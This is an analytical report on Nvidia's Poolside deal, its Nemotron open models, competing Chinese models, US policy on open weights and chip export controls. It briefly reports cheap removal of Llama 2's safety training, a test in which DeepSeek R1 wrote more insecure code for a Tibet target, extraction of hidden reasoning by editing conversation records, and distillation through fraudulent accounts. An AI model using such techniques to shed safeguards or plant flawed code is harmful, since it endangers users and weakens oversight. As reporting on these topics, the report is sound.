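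The move took work because the engineers had to restore correct output as well as improve speed. But anyone can reuse such work if the engineers publish it, and Amazon could adapt Nemotron to Trainium because Nvidia gives away the weights. NVFP4 therefore gives Nvidia an advantage in speed and cost, which matters a lot to a company that serves billions of tokens a day but very little to one that already owns AMD chips.

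### Could Chinese models move buyers to Huawei?

The Chinese models could become a reason to buy Huawei's Ascend AI chips. But the chips that DeepSeek and Moonshot have disclosed using for training are mainly Nvidia's. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and Moonshot reported using H800s to train Kimi K2. Nvidia made both the H800 and the H20, which Moonshot used in testing K3, for China to comply with American export controls.

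The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. Huawei reported the same year that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model of its own, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so such training is possible.

There is better evidence that DeepSeek has adapted finished models to Chinese chips. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it said it had chosen the model's number format for the coming generation of Chinese chips, without naming a manufacturer. Like NVFP4, the format gives groups of numbers a shared scale, but every scale must be a power of two. A chip can apply such a scale by adjusting a number's exponent, which takes simpler circuits than a full multiplication. In September 2025, Huawei supported DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp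 on the day it came out.

Developers can also adapt DeepSeek's newer models on Huawei's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training models from the V4 family on an Ascend cluster, adjusting all of their weights. Post-training starts from a finished model, so this doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to create V4. But Huang expects every large company and every country to adapt an open model to its own data, and Huawei can now offer hardware for this.

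A popular model could gradually move buyers to Huawei. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia might want to offer DeepSeek's next model. If DeepSeek writes and tests its software for Ascend first, the model will run well on Huawei's chips at release, while the Nvidia version may need weeks of work. The cloud company cares about the cost of each token, so it would buy some Ascend servers. Its engineers would learn Huawei's tools and write their own programs with them, which would make the next Huawei purchase easier. Nvidia benefited from the same process for years with CUDA.

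*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Huawei's Ascend chips, shows why software is still a serious obstacle for Huawei. Many companies run open models with a free program called vLLM. The Ascend version is a separate plug-in that rewrites or replaces large parts of the original, so it supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and these vary by version. A developer who tunes a popular model for Ascend spares every later buyer some of the work of adapting software, so a Chinese model could increase Huawei's sales more than a somewhat better Huawei chip would.

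Nvidia had little business left to lose in China. Its H200 shipments to customers there came to less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July quarter, or under $0.9 billion, and it left such sales out of its forecasts. It had more to lose in other countries, where its sales to national AI projects were growing fast. To take those sales, Huawei would need enough chips to supply those countries as well as China.

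A strong American open-weight model would give the cloud company in Malaysia an alternative that ran best on Nvidia's chips from its release. In August 2026 the cloud company hardly needed that alternative to use Nvidia's chips, because DeepSeek's models ran on them too, and Nvidia was hosting the newest one.

Huawei therefore makes most sense as a reason for the Poolside deal if the deal is treated as insurance against that risk. The $7 billion is about 2% of Nvidia's annual gross profit at the October quarter's pace, which would be a fair price for removing a one-in-ten chance of losing a fifth of one year's gross profit. But the insurance works only if developers want the American model, and Nemotron was 19 points behind Kimi K3 when Nvidia made the deal.

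### Does Nemotron compete with Nvidia's customers?

Nvidia gives its models away, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to theirs. Briski told Big Technology that Nemotron was not meant to compete with the large laboratories. "We are not going for AGI," she said, meaning artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. She thought enough other companies were already trying to build it.

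When she spoke, the largest Nemotron model had 253 billion parameters, and Nvidia had built it partly from Meta's Llama. Her description fits less well with the aim that The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026. Kimi K3 was only a few points behind the best closed models, so an American model able to compete with it could also take business from OpenAI and Anthropic. Coding, Poolside's speciality, is an important business for both.

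Nvidia would bear some of that loss itself, because it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier laboratories by August. If Nemotron reduced the value of those investments by 14%, the loss would equal the $7 billion Nvidia committed to Poolside. Kress also expected the laboratories Nvidia supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business the following year.

UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked Huang on the August call whether open models might hurt Nvidia by slowing the growth of these companies. Huang answered that customers need both open and closed models. He thought a company should rent the most capable models wherever it can, as Nvidia does for its own employees, and use open models to build specialised AI from its own knowledge. This is a reasonable account of how a large company might divide its work, but it is less convincing for ordinary programming, where a good open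 model and a closed one do the same job.

Arya asked about the opposite problem, that Nvidia was financing laboratories designing chips to replace its own. Huang replied that many custom chips handle only inference for a single cloud or service, while Nvidia's chips work at every stage and in every cloud. That may be true of OpenAI's chip, but Google uses its TPUs to train Gemini as well as to run it.

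Nemotron probably gives the laboratories little extra reason to leave Nvidia. They began looking for cheaper chips before the Poolside deal, and would have done so because of Nvidia's margin even if Nvidia had never published a model. They were also so short of computing power that they could hardly refuse GPUs in protest. The open models that OpenAI and Anthropic complained about to Washington were Chinese.

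Amazon provides the most useful evidence of how a customer reacted. It had several reasons to keep Nemotron out of its cloud, because it designs its own Trainium chips, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its Bedrock cloud service. Yet on 26 August, six days after the Poolside deal became public, Nvidia announced that Amazon would offer Nemotron on Bedrock and install the 2 million extra GPUs. The companies had probably agreed most of this before the Poolside news. Amazon was still willing to sell Nemotron, since a cloud company earns money from the computing whichever model its customers pick.

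Nvidia also had a more direct way to protect its share. In return for its guarantees, it became the only supplier of AI computing at the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease. Nvidia expects $40 billion per gigawatt from its newest systems, so the first 4.25 gigawatts would bring in about $170 billion in sales that makers of custom chips cannot compete for.

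## How did United States policy bear on the deal?

When the Poolside deal became public on 20 August 2026, the Trump administration was encouraging American companies to publish open-weight models and considering a ban on Chinese ones. Both policies favoured anyone who could offer a good American model. Nvidia welcomed the encouragement but campaigned against a ban.

### What had the government done by August 2026?

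The White House endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan argued that these models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights, but promised startups and academics better access to computing. It also called for American companies to export complete packages of AI, from chips to applications, which would need to include a model that foreign buyers want.

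A year later, American open models got a practical advantage. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing frontier models before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports. Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models were exempt, though officials might include one later if its abilities jumped. The White House did not publish the framework, so these details come from unnamed people.

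On 20 July, four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios reported that US officials were again looking for ways to limit the use of Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the options included procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings that would deter companies without an outright ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list, so listing Moonshot would do more to cut it off from American chips than to stop a bank from using weights it had already downloaded.

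Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that another idea was to make companies that use Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. That might have reduced use of the models almost as much as a ban, because few banks would accept unlimited liability to save money on tokens.

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. He told Fox Business that the administration was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology, according to Axios. Treasury sanctions usually bar Americans from doing business with the target, so they could have stopped American companies from paying Moonshot for access to K3.

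Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still considering a ban on 28 August, eight days after the Poolside news. By mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List and had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a milder approach of procurement bans, technical defences at American laboratories and support for American open models. The administration's main action that autumn, in November, targeted chips. A ban was therefore possible when Nvidia agreed to the deal, and became less likely afterwards.

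### What did Nvidia ask Washington for?

On 24 July, Huang shared a three-page letter to policymakers, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in his first post on X. The signatories argued that American leadership would depend less on having the best model than on getting AI into every part of the economy. They said open weights would let a hospital or a small manufacturer build on an advanced model without training one, keep control of its data and save expensive frontier models for the hardest problems. They also said open weights would create competition among model developers, cloud providers and chipmakers. Nvidia's support for competition among chipmakers is unusual given its share of the chip market.

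The letter opens by comparing open models to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The comparison only partly works, because a programmer can read source code, find a mistake and correct it, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still test an open model, retrain it and study its internal workings, which is much more than they can do with a closed one.

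The signatories had three requests:

1. More computing power for startups and researchers.
2. Investment in shared datasets, tools and tests.
3. No premature restrictions on open models.

The first two resemble promises in the Action Plan, and much of the money would eventually go toward GPUs. The third was the urgent one because it came four days after the reports of a possible ban.

Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot. Their third request could therefore mean that Washington should leave K3 alone, or only that it should leave American developers alone. Huang clearly wanted both left alone, since he had told Axios three days earlier that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models.

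### Who signed?

The letter started with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). DoorDash and Coinbase, which Bloomberg later named among the users of Chinese models, had also signed.

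OpenAI signed the letter even though it had warned Washington about Chinese models. Its decision is less surprising because the letter doesn't defend those models by name, and signing it didn't commit OpenAI to publishing anything.

Anthropic's absence from the August list doesn't prove opposition, because Thinking Machines, which had just released the best American open-weight model, was not on it either.

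Poolside had also signed, less than three weeks before its deal with Nvidia became public. Its signature shows that the two companies agreed about policy, as did more than 260 others.

### Is it safe to publish weights?

The signatories conceded the main point against them, that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. In 2023, researchers Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid most of the safety training in the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

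They replied that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as good. They also argued that open models let many teams look for weaknesses, while a few closed ones give attackers a small number of valuable targets. Huang went further, telling Axios that Anthropic should stop restricting access to its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos, because people could get open models regardless.

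That last argument depends on whether the American open model is much better at hacking than K3. If it is no better, publishing it gives attackers very little, since K3 is already out. If it is much better, attackers gain something new on the day of its release, and a hospital may take months to install the security updates that defenders write in response. A developer can reduce the problem by giving defenders access before it publishes the weights, which the signatories could have proposed but did not.

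The White House exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for a model that its developer can't withdraw. The exemption makes more sense as support for American open models, or as a judgement that they weren't yet good enough at hacking to worry about.

Another worry is that Chinese models might spy on their users or sabotage them. Using Moonshot's service sends data to Moonshot, but running K3 on a company's own servers doesn't by itself do so. Huang called the idea of a backdoor to Beijing a misconception, saying that companies can customise the models and confine them to sealed-off computing environments called sandboxes.

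A sandbox is much less help when a model writes code that people then use elsewhere, because any flaws in the code, deliberate or not, go with it. In 2025 CrowdStrike, a security company that was among the first to sign the letter, tested code written by DeepSeek's R1. R1 wrote code with severe security flaws about 19% of the time. When CrowdStrike told it that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

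An American model would calm some of these fears, though a buyer should test its code too.

### What was the distillation dispute about?

A developer can start distilling a closed model by opening an ordinary customer account and collecting the model's answers to a large number of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot.

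At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, Moonshot's share would be 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.025% of the 27 trillion in Poolside's training collection. Claude's output therefore can't be the source of most of the knowledge in Moonshot's models. But post-training uses far less text, and a few billion tokens of good reasoning could improve a model a lot at that stage. The accusation also predates K3 by five months, so it is only indirect evidence about how Moonshot built that model.

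Bessent said officials had found "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, which could mean several things. A developer can plant a statistical pattern in its model's word choices, and another model trained on enough of that text will pick it up. Such a pattern would be good evidence, but a Chinese model sometimes calling itself Claude would be much weaker evidence, because the web is full of text that Claude wrote.

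American companies turned to the government because their legal options were weak. Their terms of service forbid customers to build competing models from their models' outputs, but enforcing a contract against a company in Beijing is difficult. Copyright is little help because American law protects only works with a human author.

Huang told Axios that learning from other AI was "fundamental to intelligence", and that the government should punish breaches of privacy or contract without acting against the models. The letter similarly defends distillation as a common technique and calls for targeted measures against unlawful copying.

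Nvidia had its own reasons to oppose broad limits. It has used other companies' open models to write training data for Nemotron, and Poolside's Model Factory, the software Nvidia was about to license, uses AI models to rewrite documents in new forms. A rule against training on any model's outputs could have made that software much less useful.

In October, while the government deliberated, Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, according to Zhou. Users who can rewrite a model's earlier replies can sometimes extract reasoning that is normally hidden.

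### Did policy make Poolside more attractive?

If Washington had banned Chinese models, American companies that used them would have needed a replacement. The American open-weight models were much weaker than K3, so many would have found nothing comparable to run on their own servers. Some would have moved to closed models on Google's or Amazon's chips. A better Nemotron would have kept more of them on GPUs.

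Only the timing supports this motive. No statement or report from anyone involved ties the deal to a possible ban, and Nvidia was campaigning against one. Nvidia could still have wanted protection in case a ban passed, but the deal looks expensive for that purpose. It needs $9.4 billion of extra sales to pay for itself. If a ban had a one-in-four chance, the model would have to save about $38 billion of chip sales from an American ban alone to gain that much on average. That is about 8% of Nvidia's annual sales at the October 2026 pace. Many of the affected companies would have kept using Nvidia's chips anyway, with a weaker open model or a closed one.

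A good American model would also help Nvidia argue against limits on open weights. As long as the best open models are Chinese, a senator can vote to restrict all open models without doing much harm to American companies. That gets harder once American hospitals and factories depend on an American one. Nvidia's interest in this argument is documented, since it signed the letter and Huang promoted it, but the connection to Poolside is an inference. The gain was probably modest, because the White House had exempted American open models from testing two weeks before the deal became public. Nvidia might even lose the exemption if it succeeded, because officials reserved the right to review an open model whose abilities improved sharply.

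Government and defence buyers are the most natural market for an American open-weight model, because many can't use a Chinese one. The US Navy, NASA and the state of Texas all barred DeepSeek from official devices within weeks of R1's release. Poolside's staff already knew buyers like these.

Defence sales could hardly explain a $6 billion fee, and nobody has reported that they played a part in the deal. Poolside kept its contracts and its sales business, and defence contracts are small by Nvidia's standards. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Nvidia would need the equivalent of 47 such contracts, spent entirely on its chips, to reach $9.4 billion.

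### How much could Nvidia still sell in China?

Nvidia earned $17.1 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China, including Hong Kong, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Successive rules then removed nearly all of its data-centre business there. The table shows the main changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department's export office.

| Date | Change | Nvidia's China business |
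| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | $4.5 billion charge, then about $50 million of licensed H20 sales by late 2025 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | H200 shipments under $0.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies' foreign branches | No data-centre computing sales to China in August's forecast |
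| November 2026 | Licence requirement for large-scale remote access | No such sales in November's forecast either |

The H20 figures come from Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises an Nvidia filing. The charge covered chips and orders that Nvidia could no longer use.

Before January 2026, officials presumed they would refuse a licence for chips like the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. According to the text in the Federal Register, Nvidia could send China at most half as many units of a product as it shipped to American users, and the buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. That limit could not rise much because American customers had mostly moved on to newer chips.

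Nvidia faced restrictions from China as well as the United States. In CSIS's transcript of a December 2025 event, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, Huang joked that Nvidia might be the first company in history to be banned by both sides.

In May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. But a Chinese company could still rent chips, for example in a Malaysian data centre.

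The November rule also restricted China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November and stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. Bessent's Treasury, which had threatened sanctions on Chinese models in July, had therefore helped to write the rules for chips.

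Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, from 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800 and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

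That is less than a fifth of the 4,096 GPUs that Poolside used to train Laguna S 2.1, but it is enough to run 11 copies of Kimi K3 on 64 chips each. A Chinese company can still serve foreign customers from a rented data centre without reaching the limit, but it would struggle to train a frontier model there. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

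The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia, while Microsoft doesn't. This is awkward for Nvidia because regional clouds are among the buyers it hopes to win with open models. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices in Asia fell after the tightening.

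The same rule removed an export-control category that the Biden administration had created for model weights in January 2025. That category covered only the most powerful closed models, so Nemotron never needed a licence under it.

Official sales figures exclude chips that reach China through intermediaries. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Even at half of the $40 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia expects from its newest systems, those chips would be worth $30 billion. This valuation is rough and relies on a second-hand estimate, and it doesn't show that Nvidia knew where the chips were going. Huang told the Senate in December that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

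### Can Nvidia back an American model and sell to China?

According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*, Huang wanted Americans to be free to use Chinese models and wanted to sell advanced chips in China. Yet newspapers and commentators described the Poolside deal as an American answer to Chinese models. The chip sales are hard to reconcile with that aim because Moonshot and DeepSeek trained earlier models on Nvidia's hardware, and more of it would help them stay ahead of the model Nvidia was paying to build.

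Nvidia's position is commercially consistent because it gains when people use AI on its chips, whoever built the model. Huang also judges American leadership largely by who supplies the hardware. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he put first the principle that the world's AI should run on American technology. By that standard, a Chinese model running on Nvidia's chips is partly an American success.

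He argues for selling in China on the grounds that the controls have helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. He told CSIS that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20% to 30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth of the size would catch up in about five years. He expected China to build a complete set of AI technology and then export it.

Small industries can double for a few years but rarely for much longer, and China would probably have supported its own chipmakers whatever Washington did. The controls also immediately limited the computing power that Chinese laboratories could buy. Huang's argument may be right about the long run, but a government that wanted American models to lead in 2026 had good reason to withhold the chips.

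China is also worth far more to Nvidia than the Poolside deal. If China again provided 13% of sales, Nvidia would earn about $60 billion a year in revenue there at the October 2026 pace, and about $45 billion in gross profit. The $7 billion commitment would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a single year of such access by 16 percentage points. An open-weight model seems unlikely to do that, and the rules became stricter three months after the deal.

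Whatever support Nvidia may have hoped the deal would win in Washington, members of both parties questioned Huang in early December about chips reaching China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reports have linked to diversion. They also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he denied giving her confidential information. He spent nearly 12 hours before the House, mostly answering that he didn't know or couldn't recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Curi's *Willful blindness* (2026) reports that a senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling.

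Jensen Huang got little credit for open models. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said the race with China was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

Huang had become more careful by then. He told the House that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). The day before, Nvidia had announced that cloud companies renting out its chips would have to verify who was using them and where, according to Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

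In his written statement to the Senate, Huang still defended open models as important to America's freedom to innovate, but he no longer urged Americans to use Chinese ones. He mentioned neither Poolside nor Nemotron, perhaps because the hearing was about export controls or because his lawyers wanted a short statement. Still, if Nvidia had spent $6 billion partly to look patriotic, he probably would have brought it up.

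## Has Nvidia since built an open-weight model that rivals the Chinese ones?

By early December 2026, Nvidia had not released an open-weight model that rivaled Kimi K3. It had published several small, fast models and presented a more ambitious family, Nemotron 4. The first Nemotron 4 model is due in early 2027, and the largest has no release date.

### Which models can people download?

The table lists the language models that Nvidia presented between August and early December. The first appeared nine days before the Poolside deal became public.

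| Model | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Presented | Available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 / 3 | 11 August | now |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 / 12 | 15 October | now |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | 74 / 9 | 15 October | now |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | – | 15 October | now |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | 8 | 1 December | mid-December |
| Nemotron 4 Super | undisclosed | 1 December | early 2027 |
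| Nemotron 4 Ultra and Lightning | undisclosed | 1 December | after Super |

Super VL, the largest new model already available, accepts images, documents and video as well as text, according to NVIDIA (2026). DeepSeek's V4 handles only text, so a company using it needs a second model to process scanned invoices.

Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* that Nvidia trained Super VL on about 26 trillion tokens. Post-training used 3.8 million examples and reinforcement learning in 100 environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Nvidia also published datasets on subjects such as tool use, finance and safety, so it remained more open than DeepSeek and Moonshot.

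NVIDIA's model card for Lightning lists its licence as OpenMDW 1.1, which is permissive and written for AI models. Unsloth repackages the larger and smaller Bolt models for personal computers, and its pages for them, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* and *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF*, list the same licence. OpenMDW is about as permissive as DeepSeek's licence and more permissive than Moonshot's.

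Nvidia designed Bolt 74B to run on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. To fit, it stores weights in 2 bits, so each can take only four values before scaling. If all 74 billion weights use 2 bits, they fill 18.5 gigabytes and leave about 5 for everything else, including the text the model is processing. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which had nearly matched DeepSeek's flagship in August, would also fit on that card, taking about 15 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight.

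Much of Nvidia's other work on open models does not compete with DeepSeek or Kimi. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists models for business tables, self-driving vehicles, biology and quantum computing. In December Nvidia added GR00T 2, a model for robots. In Nvidia's own tests, robots using GR00T 2 with a reasoning agent assembled three toys with success rates of at least 97%, compared with 71% to 84% without the agent, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*輝達發表新一代AI模型Nemotron 4 推論吞吐量最高達5倍、明年初登場*, 2026).

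### How fast is Super VL?

Nvidia mainly advertises Super VL's speed. Its chart shows the model, run by the hosting company Baseten, producing more than 600 tokens a second on the tool-using tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Nvidia says this is five times the speed of Inkling Small, which implies about 120 tokens a second for that model. Laguna S 2.1 writes an average of 249,000 tokens per attempt on DeepSWE. Writing that many would take about 7 minutes at 600 tokens a second and about 35 minutes at 120, not counting the time spent running tools.

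Part of the speed comes from speculative decoding. A model normally produces one token at a time and has to fetch its active weights from memory for each one. With speculative decoding, a faster method drafts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. If the draft is four tokens long and each token has an 80% chance of being right when the ones before it are, the model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass on average instead of one.

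Nvidia also compressed the weights into NVFP4, its 4-bit format, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. This recovers some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

Super VL should also be cheap to run. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes up about 68 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre GPU. Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs for K3, which also uses almost nine times as many parameters per token.

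### Is it as good as the Chinese models?

Super VL is probably much less capable than K3. According to Dotson, Nvidia described Super VL as comparable to the company's largest reasoning models at a fifth of their size. The largest of those models was Nemotron 3 Ultra.

If Super VL matches Ultra, it is about 19 points behind K3 on the Intelligence Index, 15 behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and 14 behind Qwen 3.8 27B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. The best closed model in August, Claude Opus 5, was 25 points ahead. These gaps are estimates based on Nvidia's description, and they compare an October model with its competitors from August. They would be wider if other developers have released better models since then.

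A model like Super VL may still be the better choice for some customers. A company that processes millions of similar documents can post-train the model on its own examples until it does that job well, and the company then has little use for K3's broader abilities. But Nvidia reportedly wanted a model that could compete with DeepSeek and K3, and Super VL is a different kind of product.

### What happened to the trillion-parameter model?

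The Information reported on 11 August that Nvidia was building Nemotron 4 to challenge the best open models, citing employees who worked on it. They expected the largest version to have at least a trillion parameters. Nvidia had not finished the final training, but they thought the model could be ready as early as late autumn. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relies mainly on The Information's report.

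Nvidia did not confirm the details. Briski said in a statement that the company was investing in Nemotron because every company and country needs "accessible frontier open models". So, at least according to the people building Nemotron 4, Nvidia already had the same aim for it that The Wall Street Journal later attributed to the Poolside deal.

On 1 December, Nvidia presented the Nemotron 4 family at a conference in Washington. Super is for AI agents, Ultra is for harder tasks and Lightning is for low-cost routine ones, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). Nvidia announced that Super will come out first, in early 2027. Faisal notes in *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models* (2026) that Nvidia gave no dates for the other two and did not disclose Super's parameter count or training data.

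The trillion-parameter model is presumably Ultra, the name Nvidia also gave its largest Nemotron 3 model. The employees had given late autumn only as the earliest possible date, so Nvidia has not broken a promise, but the model will arrive at least a few months later than they had hoped.

Nvidia may have had reasons to present the models before they were ready. In *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, Hintze suspected that the company wanted to be in the news for its products again after many negative headlines. The announcement also came the same week Congress questioned Huang.

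### Can anyone check Nvidia's claims about Nemotron 4?

Hintze points out that nobody outside Nvidia has published a test of Nemotron 4 Super. Nvidia promises "frontier accuracy" and token generation up to five times faster, but press accounts disagree about what it is comparing the model with. Faisal writes that it is the model's predecessors, Hintze writes that it is similar models, and 自由時報 reports that Nvidia has not said.

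The difference matters because Nvidia also advertised Super VL in October as up to five times faster than other open models of its size. If Nemotron 4 Super is five times faster than Super VL, it could produce about 3,000 tokens a second under the same conditions. If it is five times faster than a competitor such as Inkling Small, it would produce about 600, the same as Super VL. These figures are rough because throughput also depends on how many people share a GPU.

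Accuracy is the harder problem, because Nvidia would have to close the 19-point gap to match K3. Moonshot gained 14 points between K2.6 and K3, and DeepSeek gained 9 between its April preview and its August model. Nvidia would therefore need a bigger gain than either made just to reach K3's July 2026 level. That is possible, because Nvidia has more computing power than they do and can copy their published designs. But K3 will be about six months old when Super comes out.

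Nvidia will also have more American competition. Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model, Ergo, on the same day as Nemotron 4, according to Faisal. Amazon has good reason to make Ergo run well on its own Trainium chips.

### How much of this can Poolside take credit for?

Poolside deserves almost no credit for the Nvidia models that people can download. Nvidia presented Lightning before the deal became public and Super VL exactly eight weeks afterward. Poolside had needed almost nine weeks for Laguna S 2.1, a model of nearly the same size, so the new staff could at most have helped with the last stages of Super VL's post-training.

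It is less clear whether the deal could affect Nemotron 4 Super. Nvidia was already working on the Nemotron 4 family when it made the deal, and a developer can't change a model's architecture late in training without starting again. But post-training comes last, and an early-2027 release would be at least 19 weeks after the deal. That is enough time for new engineers to add coding tasks and improve the reinforcement learning, which was Poolside's strength. Super VL was trained in 100 environments, which also suggests there was room for more variety, though an environment can hold many tasks and isn't comparable with one of Poolside's million containers.

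Poolside's staff could have the most influence on Ultra. Training a model takes roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens operations. If Ultra has 50 billion active parameters and Nvidia trains it on 26 trillion tokens, as it did Super VL, that is about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. At 10^15 useful operations a second per GPU, the 4,096 GPUs that Poolside used for S 2.1 would take about 22 days, and Nvidia could use many more. Breakdowns and restarts make training take longer, and the experiments beforehand can take months. Even so, by this estimate Nvidia had time to start Ultra's main training run again after August if Poolside's methods turned out to be worth it.

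It is not known whether Nvidia did anything like this. Neither the 109 job offers nor 권's figure of about 100 engineers for Nemotron shows how many people started work, so it isn't clear how much of the team Nvidia hired.

In their accounts of the December announcement, 凤凰网 and Hintze credit partners in the Nemotron Coalition, including Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and the South Korean company Naver, but neither mentions Poolside. This is weak evidence that Poolside contributed nothing, because anyone who had moved from Poolside would be an Nvidia employee by then and would not appear in a list of partners. According to Faisal, coalition members supply datasets, training environments and records of agents at work. Poolside's system produces much the same things, so any contribution it made is harder to separate from theirs.

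Better test scores would not settle the question either. Poolside's methods might explain a large improvement in Nemotron 4 on long coding tasks, but DeepSeek improved greatly at such tasks between April and August without Poolside's help. A technical report on Nemotron 4 could provide better evidence. Nvidia usually publishes its training recipes, and a specialist could compare them with the methods Poolside described for Laguna, such as its AutoMixer program for choosing the data mixture.

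### Is anyone using the new models?

Nvidia has published customers' results but not how many people use the new models. It reports that companies including Scale AI, Ramp and AI21 post-trained Super VL for their own work, with gains such as 40 times lower running costs and 40% higher accuracy. In December, according to the Liberty Times (自由時報), it cited Microsoft, Salesforce and CrowdStrike, which had post-trained existing Nemotron models and reported accuracy gains of up to 60%.

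These results show that large companies have tried the models, but they are little help in comparing Nemotron with Qwen or DeepSeek. A 60% gain in accuracy could mean a rise from 50% to 80% or from 10% to 16%. Replacing a large closed model with a small open one can also cut costs greatly, whichever small model the company chooses. A fair comparison would post-train Nemotron and Qwen on the same data and run both on the same chips.

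In December, Nvidia named DoorDash, one of the American companies that reportedly run Chinese models, as a user of Kumo, Nvidia's family of models and tools for tables of business data. Kumo does a different job from a language model, so DoorDash may well have kept its Chinese models.

### What has Poolside done since?

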